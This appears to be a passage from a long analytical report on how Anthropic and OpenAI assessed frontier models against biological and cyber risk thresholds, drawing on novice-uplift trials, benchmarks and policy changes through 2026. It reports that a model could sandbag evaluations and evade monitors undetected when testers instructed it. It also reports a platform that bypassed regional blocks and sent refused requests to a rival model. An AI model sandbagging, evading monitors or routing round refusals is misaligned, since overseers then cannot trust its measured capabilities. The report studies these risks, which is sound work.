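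The events of 2025 only partly fit an explanation based on commercial motives. If the companies had wanted publicity, Anthropic would have gained from putting Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 too, and OpenAI could have made headlines in April by designating o3. Neither did so. Concern about cost fits the Sonnet 4 decision somewhat better, because a classifier that uses the same amount of computing per word adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model. This is not evidence that cost influenced the decision, which the test results also supported. But it is a reason to want outside scrutiny most when a company clears a model, because clearing it also saves the company money.

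### Rivals that made no designation

When Opus 4 came out, customers could already use OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither company had placed its model over a biological threshold. Some critics thought both models were about as likely as Opus 4 to be over Anthropic's threshold and had much weaker protection. The critics have a good case for o3, which led on the virology questions. Google moved closer to the other two companies in August, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, had reached an early-warning level for help with biological weapons. It did not conclude that the model had crossed its capability threshold.

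These differences come partly from the rules, since a competitor without Anthropic's restrictive default could see the same scores and do nothing without breaking any promise.

The gap between companies also reduces what any single designation achieves. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model, so the strong protections on Opus 4 block only the help that rival models would not give. OpenAI acknowledged in June that not every organisation would take the same precautions and that AI with these abilities might soon be widely available. One company's caution could still matter if its model was better than the others, as the red-teamers thought Opus 4 was, or if its example made caution normal. Critics say the arrangement leaves a great deal to goodwill, and Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the publication Transformer's verdict that humanity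 was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

Voluntary safeguards are easier to keep up when they are less burdensome. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it turned several of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. But it still promised at least the ASL-3 protections for models over its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors did, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

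### Two promises that Anthropic changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including both the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and the tests that would give warning of them. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, the company's policy described the abilities in general terms but did not list the tests, and critics accused it of quietly dropping a commitment.

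Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date. The October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, and changes to the policy needed the board's approval and consultation with the outside trust. Anthropic could also have said that it had never determined that Opus 4 was over the ASL-3 threshold, but this would have been a weak defence because it was treating the model as if it were. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up comparison of the two versions, but did not draw attention to it in its main summary.

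Anthropic partly kept the substance of its promise. In March 2025, it added the threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it ran three tests against that threshold before releasing Opus 4. But one of those tests had no clear pass mark, a problem that keeping the original promise would have prevented. If Anthropic had defined its warning signs before it needed them, its claim to have ruled out ASL-4 would have been easier to check.

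Anthropic made the other change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, when it narrowed the scope of its security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded every "sophisticated insider", which Anthropic defines as a person who has standing access to systems that process the model's weights, or who can request temporary access. It called the revision minor.

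Critics doubted that it was. Anthropic did not say how many of its employees fell into the excluded group, and if most of its technical staff did, the standard had become much weaker. Criminals commonly break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so a defence against outside gangs may not help much if it can't also withstand a misused staff account. The timing suggested a worse possibility, that Anthropic had found it could not meet the old standard and had lowered it to launch.

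Anthropic's defence was that theft adds little to the danger from beginners. This is plausible for direct theft, because an amateur with a science degree is unlikely to steal the weights of a leading AI model. But professional thieves might steal them for other reasons and pass them on. The ASL-3 report that Anthropic published the following week warned that a thief could use stolen weights to get the "persistent and unfettered access" its safeguards were meant to prevent. Requiring a second person's approval does help when a hacker controls only one account. As for the suspicion about the launch, Anthropic may have complied throughout, because the policy allowed temporary measures while a standard was unmet, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to tell.

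### OpenAI's security claim

OpenAI's framework required strong protection against both theft and misuse for a High model. For ChatGPT agent, the public evidence that OpenAI met this requirement is a short passage in the system card. It lists access control, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data and monitoring, in nearly the same words as the company's June announcement. OpenAI said in the system card that it had activated the safeguards associated with High models, but not that it had met the security standard for them, so it is unclear whether it was claiming to have done so.

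OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for some of this. A detailed account of its defences would help thieves, and it says that the Safety Advisory Group saw a longer internal report. But it could keep the details secret and still let an independent auditor examine them and publish a verdict. It did roughly this for its filters, naming the outside groups that attacked them and reporting what they found. It reported no such test of its security. Anthropic published much more, including the list of attackers it considered, its main controls and its outside certifications, and described audits of its early designs. Its critics still could not establish whether it had met its own standard the day before it changed that standard.

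## What later trials with novices found

When the two companies made their decisions, almost nobody had measured whether a chatbot helps a beginner do real laboratory work. Anthropic had tried once, in 2024, when it asked eight people to carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had seen no sign of uplift and that everyone, including the people without Claude, had done surprisingly well.

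The control group in this pilot already succeeded, so the pilot could hardly have found uplift even if Claude had been useful. Anthropic thought the result suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had claimed, but acknowledged that the study was very small and the procedures fairly basic. The pilot gave almost no information about the model, but it was mildly worrying for someone deciding in May 2025 because it gave a little evidence that beginners could manage simple laboratory work without one.

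Anthropic was also helping to fund a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio. The study ran from 26 June 2025, five weeks after the release of Opus 4, to 22 August, two weeks after that of GPT-5. The results came out in February 2026.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a wet-lab trial by the research group Active Site. The participants were 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Their training was close to the "basic technical background" in both companies' thresholds, although most had not finished a degree.

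The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3, and GPT-5 once it was released. The models' safety classifiers were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots beforehand.

Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together, the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them.

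Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three middle tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI models and five without them completed all three.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
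| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Why nine completions settle so little

The main result looks like evidence that the models didn't help, but its interval runs from a large harm to more than a doubling. The usual approximation for the standard error of a ratio of two success rates shows why:

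SE(ln R) = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who succeeded in each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, the standard error is 0.65, which gives an interval of about 0.2 to 2.8. (Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers, which gives the slightly narrower interval in the table.) Nearly all of the 0.65 comes from 1/4 and 1/5. If the trial had included fifteen thousand people and had the same nine successes, the interval would have been about as wide.

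The researchers had expected more. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, or roughly 14 and 31 completions. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the control group's actual success rate, the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is meaningful evidence against the models doubling the chance of success, but it does not rule that out. Four of the nine completions were in the group with models. If the models made no difference, each completion was about equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of exactly four falling in the group with models is 25%. If the models doubled the chance of success, each completion had about a two-in-three chance of falling in that group, and the chance of exactly four is 10%. Someone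 who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should therefore put the chance of a doubling at about 29% afterwards.

The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates than about their ratio. The forecasters had expected the models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 10-point decrease to a 7-point increase. The ratio they had predicted, a little over 2, is still inside its interval. Most beginners failed with or without a model, and the models did not enable a large share of them to do the work within eight weeks.

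### Signs of a smaller effect

The other outcomes mostly favoured the models. Participants who had them succeeded more often at growing cells, and did so about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with the models and 63% without, a statistically significant difference by the usual test. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust their tests for the number of tasks they compared. With five independent comparisons and no real effect, at least one would appear significant by chance more than a fifth of the time.

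They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of them, but the steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model of the furthest step each person reached, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

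After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that access to the models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result's interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) For the three middle tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

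The researchers chose this analysis after they knew that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Five tasks are also few for judging what happens on a "typical" one. Still, the analysis makes better use of the data than a comparison of four people with five, and the best reading of the trial is probably that the benefit was modest. In mid-2025 that finding would have surprised the forecasters, who expected a larger benefit, and would have been little help to anyone who had to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold.

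### The study on computers

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains. Its participants worked on a computer (*in silico*) rather than in a lab, answering questions and solving problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology questions that Anthropic and OpenAI had used. Some had only the internet, while others could also consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Only 11% used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

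People with the models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The laboratory trial's figures are ratios of success rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4.16×. On the odds scale, the gain in growing cells in that trial is about 1.8× rather than 1.25×, so the gap between the two studies is still wide but smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

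On three of the four question sets with expert scores, beginners with models did better than experts who had only the internet. The virology questions are an example:

- beginners with the internet scored 5.1%;
- experts scored 22.2%;
- beginners with models scored 27.7%.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the beginners, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the beginners ample time. The samples were also small. Ten people without a science background gave all the written and multiple-choice answers, alternating between working with and without the models, and another 47 with technical backgrounds did the longer programming tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models, which would-be attackers may lack.

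Access to models raised scores on every task set except one, a long virology task on which the internet group scored 58% and the group with models 53%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they think this removed most of the models' advantage, because much of a model's help to a beginner is in finding the right source. Their explanation fits SecureBio's view that ChatGPT agent improved mainly at searching the literature, but the result is weak evidence because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

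The researchers also reported that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty with the safeguards. In fact, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker finding. Many of the questions were also of a kind that the companies' ordinary safeguards rarely refuse.

This study would have strengthened the case for precaution in mid-2025, but it would not have helped decision-makers choose which model to restrict. Participants moved freely between companies' models, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

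### Why the gains did not reach the laboratory

A written task requires only an answer, which a person can copy from the model and usually should. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49%, while beginners using them scored 25% because they overruled correct answers, prompted the models poorly or chose the wrong model's reply. In a laboratory, deferring to the model is not enough, because the person also has to turn its answer into something that works.

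Errors also matter more in a laboratory than on a written test. Someone who answers 28% of the virology questions correctly has done better than an expert, but would be wrong about most of the problems they met at the bench and would not know which ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time. In the laboratory trial, people with models made their first requests for DNA-assembly materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones, because the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials.

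Low baselines on question tests exaggerate the contrast with the laboratory results. When the control group gets 5% of questions right, a model can raise the score up to twentyfold. In the laboratory, 55% of the control group grew cells, so even a model that helped everyone succeed could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8.

Many people expected tacit knowledge to be the main explanation, and some of the evidence supports them. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see a technique as much as read about it. Two in five people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have made the difference.

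But the pattern across the tasks does not fit the theory well. Growing cells was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, since it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. More than half of the beginners managed it with the internet alone, and the models seem to have helped most clearly on this task. Most people failed to assemble DNA, and much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right pieces and materials, which takes explicit knowledge and careful reasoning. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice about these choices.

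If that is right, laboratory work remained a barrier to novices in 2025 partly because the models made mistakes, which developers can fix more easily than a person's clumsiness. Sceptics can reply that the trial made the hard parts easier than they would be in reality, because it supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some procedures, and never required participants to use the product of one task in the next. Both points seem sound. A better model might help novices more, but they would still face difficulties that the trial removed or reduced.

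Scholars also disagree about whether skill is the barrier at all. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who points out that people with the skill to use a biological weapon do not necessarily want to. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, and attacks are extremely rare. The companies worry about people who have the motive but lack the skill. Trials with volunteers cannot measure how many such people there are, or how many would choose a biological weapon over an easier one.

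### The temptation to compare 2.62 with 2.8

The top of the laboratory trial's pooled interval is 2.62×, below the 2.8× rule-out line in Anthropic's planning trial. Even though this comparison cautiously uses the top of the interval, it does not establish that Opus 4 was below the line.

That conclusion would be a mistake, because the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic's ratio compares average marks for a written plan that covers the whole route to a weapon. The pooled ratio compares how often people succeed at a single harmless task. If the models raised the chance of success by 1.42 times at each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9 times, so the same data could fall on either side of 2.8× depending on whether one counts stages or the whole chain. (The pooled estimate for the three middle tasks was only 1.32×, so there is no sign of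 such multiplication in the trial, but with nine completions it would have been hard to see.)

The baselines also differ. The baseline in Anthropic's planning trial left room for an uplift of up to 4×, but the baseline for growing cells was too high for any model to reach 2.8×. Hong and colleagues' trial did not measure Opus 4 specifically, because participants used whichever models they liked, and Claude models produced about a quarter of the text. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, since with better tools and more practice, users could do more with the same models.

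Even a perfectly measured laboratory ratio would have to be converted into a risk of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by humans would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found an uplift of 5×, which was also the upper line in Anthropic's planning trial. The forecast is informed guesswork, but it shows that the danger the thresholds describe need not rise by the same factor as laboratory uplift.

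### What is known about newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which beginners used 2026 models, so the evidence about those models comes from testing them without human users.

Some of those tests suggest that a gap remains between answering questions and doing practical work. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder successor to the LAB-Bench questions that Anthropic used, with open answers and more realistic settings. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on it than on the older version. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 149 real cases in which scientists had to adapt published procedures. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models' advice is better than what beginners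 had in 2025, but it still contains many errors that a beginner might not notice.

A result from *ABC-Bench* (2026) points the other way. The benchmark contains biology programming tasks on which leading models already match or exceed experts. In a real-world test, o4-mini, which OpenAI had placed below High, wrote and ran a procedure that successfully assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. If a robot does the handling, a beginner's lack of manual skill matters less, and the DNA assembly that stopped most of the trial's participants becomes partly a programming problem. But few beginners own such a robot, and one success in a well-equipped laboratory doesn't show that an amateur could repeat it.

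The researchers who ran the laboratory trial had argued for repeating such work as models advance. One of them, writing for METR (2026), recalled that o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties in early 2025, and that it was still unclear whether o3 could help a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The same uncertainty applies to every model released since August 2025.

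### Real users who worried Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of possible misuse of the company's products for developing biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no AI company had published such an account of its own products before. All five cases involved working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. It was concerned by the mix of dangerous subject matter, links to states and efforts to hide who was asking.

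Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application for such work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and bypassed Anthropic's regional blocks. Its developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

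The other researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the whole exchange used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have.

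The remaining cases got past the classifiers. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. Two others worked on toxins for stated medical purposes. Anthropic said this was by design, because it had built the classifiers to keep beginners from known, potentially catastrophic weapons, and these researchers were experts working on something else. It now thinks the safe way to offer its strongest biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users.

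These cases are hard to assess from outside. The National (2026) noted on 10 September that Anthropic gave no details of the affiliation that had worried it. Anthropic also did not name the countries. It picked the cases because they were notable, and a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

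The published accounts of real use also include no beginners so far, although both companies' thresholds centre on one, a person with a science degree who wants to kill. This is weak evidence that beginners aren't trying, because Anthropic found the users in these accounts partly by looking at state institutions, where an isolated amateur would not turn up.

The bird flu case would have been the most useful of the five to a decision-maker in mid-2025. The safeguards that came with Opus 4's precautionary designation pushed a determined expert to weaker models, including Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared the same day.

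## What became of the designations

As of early October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a final verdict on Claude Opus 4 or lifted its designation, and the same is true of OpenAI and ChatGPT agent.

In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, a modest upgrade to Opus 4, and again applied the ASL-3 Standard "as a precautionary measure" (*System Card Addendum*, 2025). The upgrade was too small to require new tests under Anthropic's policy, but the company ran some automated ones anyway, giving low priority to those already saturated. It did not run uplift trials or red-teaming. Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 on one long virology task, above the rule-in line of 0.80, and 0.67 on the other, in the middle zone. Opus 4 had scored in the same ranges, so the new results did not settle the question left open in May of whether the standard was necessary.

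A firmer answer would have required a large planning trial. Even on the most favourable reading of its figures, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people per group to distinguish Opus 4's result from the rule-out threshold. If the trial had succeeded, Anthropic could have removed the filters from a model that it was already replacing with better ones.

By November Anthropic had changed its wording, writing in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it had applied ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Its summary of the decision cited strong performance across many evaluations but did not name a result that had resolved the doubt from May. ASL-3 protections, first applied as a precaution, had become standard for top Claude models.

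### Trying to rule out ASL-4

Once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place, Anthropic used its tests to show that each model stayed below the ASL-4 threshold for helping state weapons programmes. For Opus 4.1, it relied mostly on comparisons with Opus 4. Like Opus 4, the new model scored below the rule-out line on four of six computational tasks. It averaged 0.48 ± 0.09 on the creative biology questions, compared with 0.47 ± 0.09 for Opus 4 and 0.41 ± 0.1 for Sonnet 3.7 in May. Each increase was within the margin of error, as it would be if capability were rising in steps too small for any single comparison to detect.

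Anthropic found it harder to rule out the threshold for Opus 4.5. In an uplift trial with experts, participants who used the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models. They still made errors that would have kept their protocols from working, and Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the threshold, but it acknowledged that the rule-out was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like". It attributed much of the uncertainty to its limited understanding of state weapons programmes, partly because it could not get access to the relevant information. A larger trial would not have resolved this uncertainty, because Anthropic did not know which abilities mattered most or how they translated into risk.

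Anthropic's two decisions seem hard to reconcile. In May, it restricted Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. In November, it found that Opus 4.5 was below the higher one, although the evidence was less clear than it wanted. The ASL-3 safeguards had been ready in May, whereas ASL-4 would have required much stronger protections that Anthropic did not have. This revives the suspicion that companies find a threshold crossed only when they can already meet its requirements. Anthropic could argue that the higher threshold was much further away, and the failed protocols support that. Still, nobody outside the company could check whether it had applied the same standard of confidence both times.

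Anthropic met a similar difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.5 had roughly reached them. So the company surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do that job.

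Anthropic then made the answer matter less. A model over this threshold would need a written case that it was unlikely to do harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic promised to write such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company said it would no longer have to make "difficult calls about edge cases" to comply. The promise made routine the reasoning behind a precautionary designation, which is that a company can skip proving that a requirement does not apply when meeting it is easier.

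Outsiders had also begun to doubt the old procedure. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic replaced the process before it released Opus 5.

### The policy of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take but will not promise to take alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

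The first threshold in the new policy, for known weapons, is close to the one that governed Opus 4, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The second covers helping groups such as expert teams with moderate resources to acquire novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In later documents, the company calls them CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
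|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | people with basic technical training | for example, expert teams with moderate resources |
| What Anthropic promises | protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | the same strength of protection over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| What Anthropic recommends to the industry | a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more able to cause catastrophe | the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security against theft |

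Under the new policy, shown in the right-hand column, less depends on the question that troubled Anthropic in November, whether a model had crossed the upper weapons threshold. The old policy would have required ASL-4 safeguards before Anthropic released such a model. In the new one, Anthropic promises to extend its existing kind of protection to more subjects, and it recommends, but does not promise, defences that could stop well-funded attackers. Wrongly deciding that a model has not crossed the threshold therefore leaves fewer safeguards missing, and deciding that it has crossed requires less of the company. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic solved a measurement problem partly by making less depend on the measurement.

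Anthropic also stopped specifying in advance which evaluations would show whether a model had passed a threshold, writing that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on them. In place of safety levels, the policy calls for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. The argument covers the safeguards as well as the model, so a company could concede that its model would be dangerous without filters and still argue that the product was safe. Evidence about jailbreaks and theft matters more in such an argument than a test score. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It thought the best remedy was for outside bodies to judge the arguments, eventually through national regulation.

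Until then, the main check is a Risk Report that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, and it must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The most capable models also need an outside review. A separate roadmap sets public goals for improving the safeguards. GovAI noted that Anthropic would consider missing these goals a poor reflection on the company, but did not treat them as hard commitments.

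The reports are suited to cases where the answer for a given model is uncertain, because the company can revise its estimate every few months without waiting for a conclusive test. They also make it harder to catch the company breaking a rule. Readers of a Risk Report have to weigh a long argument with some passages removed, whereas in 2025 they could compare 2.53 with 2.8 and ask why Anthropic had not cleared the model.

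### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In its first assessment under the new policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card. This was close to the kind of finding that the company never made about Opus 4. Anthropic thought that its existing safeguards kept the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

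The change from "cannot rule out" to "likely crossed" did not come from a decisive experiment. The evidence was of the same kind that Anthropic had collected for Opus 4, but the scores were higher:

- Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long virology tasks, over the 0.80 line on both.
- On SecureBio's virology questions it scored 57.4%, against 48.3% for Opus 4.6.
- More than a dozen experts red-teamed it and gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4. They described it as a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time.
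- In a trial on writing virology protocols, people using it made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5.

Nobody in the last trial produced a complete protocol. The average mark was 27% in the control group and 68% with the strongest version of Mythos Preview, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic measured the same uplift for Opus 4 in 2025. The tasks were different, so the two figures cannot be compared directly, but the match suggests that the uplift ratio did not suddenly jump past a threshold. The results for the older models are also a reason for caution, because people using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using its predecessor.

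Anthropic said it thought the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold because the model gives specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. This is only indirect evidence, since CB-1 concerns people with basic training. A model that saves a virologist a week may not enable a chemistry graduate to do work they otherwise couldn't, and none of the tests listed in the summary put beginners in a laboratory. The inference is still reasonable as a judgement of likelihood, and it would also have been reasonable for Opus 4, though slightly weaker.

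The effect of declaring a model over the threshold had changed most. In 2025, declaring Opus 4 over it would have gone beyond what the tests supported without adding to the model's protections. By 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the ASL-3 protections, which were already in operation, for models over CB-1. It could therefore say a model was "likely" over the threshold without having to defend where the boundary lay.

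The finding on CB-2 rested more on the model's weaknesses. Mythos Preview was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning, at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and at judging how confident to be, and it tended to favour complicated solutions over practical ones. In a trial on catastrophic scenarios, the assessors judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. On a modelling test from Dyno Therapeutics, however, it was the first model to come close to leading human experts. Anthropic's finding depends on the model lacking judgement, which is harder to score than knowledge and which developers are working hard to improve.

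Later in the spring Anthropic changed the threshold itself. Version 3.3 of its policy, effective 26 May, revised the definition of novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that the old wording covered any significant help to dangerous groups, while the new wording covered only a model that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. He called this a strictly harder threshold to cross and criticised Anthropic for describing the change in a system card as a clarification. That criticism is fair, because a reader who sees "CB-2 not crossed" before and after the change will probably assume that the two findings mean the same thing. There may be a good case that top specialists are the real bottleneck, but Anthropic should expect suspicion when it narrows a threshold that its models are approaching.

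Anthropic mostly avoided making new determinations for its other models by comparing them with models it had already assessed. It released Opus 4.7 in April under the same ASL-3 Standard as Opus 4.6, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic found in May that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond its most capable model, and in July that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This reasoning is sounder than the comparison that cleared Sonnet 4, which Anthropic lightly protected because it resembled another lightly protected model. A model that is no more capable than a heavily protected one can use the same safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the same result as for Mythos Preview.

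### OpenAI's tests for Critical

OpenAI also kept its designation without announcing a conclusion about the model that first prompted it, and its wording changed in much the same way as Anthropic's. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), which covers a model built for life scientists, reports that the model "met our threshold for High capability". A later passage returns to the wording of 2025 and describes OpenAI as "treating this launch as High", as it had with GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether OpenAI thought it had settled the question of whether the threshold was met or had stopped asking it.

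The scores had risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra, the company's new flagship, scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, well above the 36.4% indicative threshold. SecureBio measured 57.8% on its virology questions, compared with 41.4% for gpt-5-thinking thirteen months earlier, and 65.9% on human pathogens, compared with 53.7%. The comparison is rough because the Astra figures leave out questions the model refused to answer. OpenAI thought TroubleshootingBench might be approaching saturation and was considering retiring it. A nearly saturated test can support keeping the High designation but is not much use for deciding whether a model has gone beyond it.

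OpenAI needed tests of the Critical threshold, which in biology includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In June it used two, on protein binding and DNA design, with indicative thresholds of 50% and 80%. By September it said the thresholds it had used were 30% and 90%, and it was retiring both tests. In one test, each question offered five candidates, exactly one of them right. The models were not supposed to know how many were right, but some versions of the model worked it out from the name of a setting in the test environment. Astra scored 0%, although anyone who knew that only one candidate was right could have scored about 20% by guessing, so the result probably reflects how the model answered as much as what it knew.

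OpenAI kept one older test and added three. In all four, the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments. The three new tests use unpublished data, so the model cannot look up the answers.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a protein affect its activity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
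| Which viruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra stayed below all four thresholds, and OpenAI placed it below Critical in biology. On the first test it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529. The margins look comfortable, but OpenAI said that thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. The tasks are also narrower than designing a new threat. A model that cannot do them probably cannot design one, although the tests might miss a model that could do so by a different route.

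A more troubling weakness is that a rule-out depends on low scores reflecting the model's real ability. OpenAI reported that when its testers pushed Astra to underperform on evaluations and instructed it to evade the monitors, the model could do so undetected. OpenAI had no sign that Astra had done this on the biology tests. But the framework's remedy for sandbagging, a conservative upper bound on the true score, is hard to apply when nobody can detect the sandbagging.

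### The same rule in cybersecurity

OpenAI's framework also covers cyberattacks. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that level. Six months later it had to consider the Critical level. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

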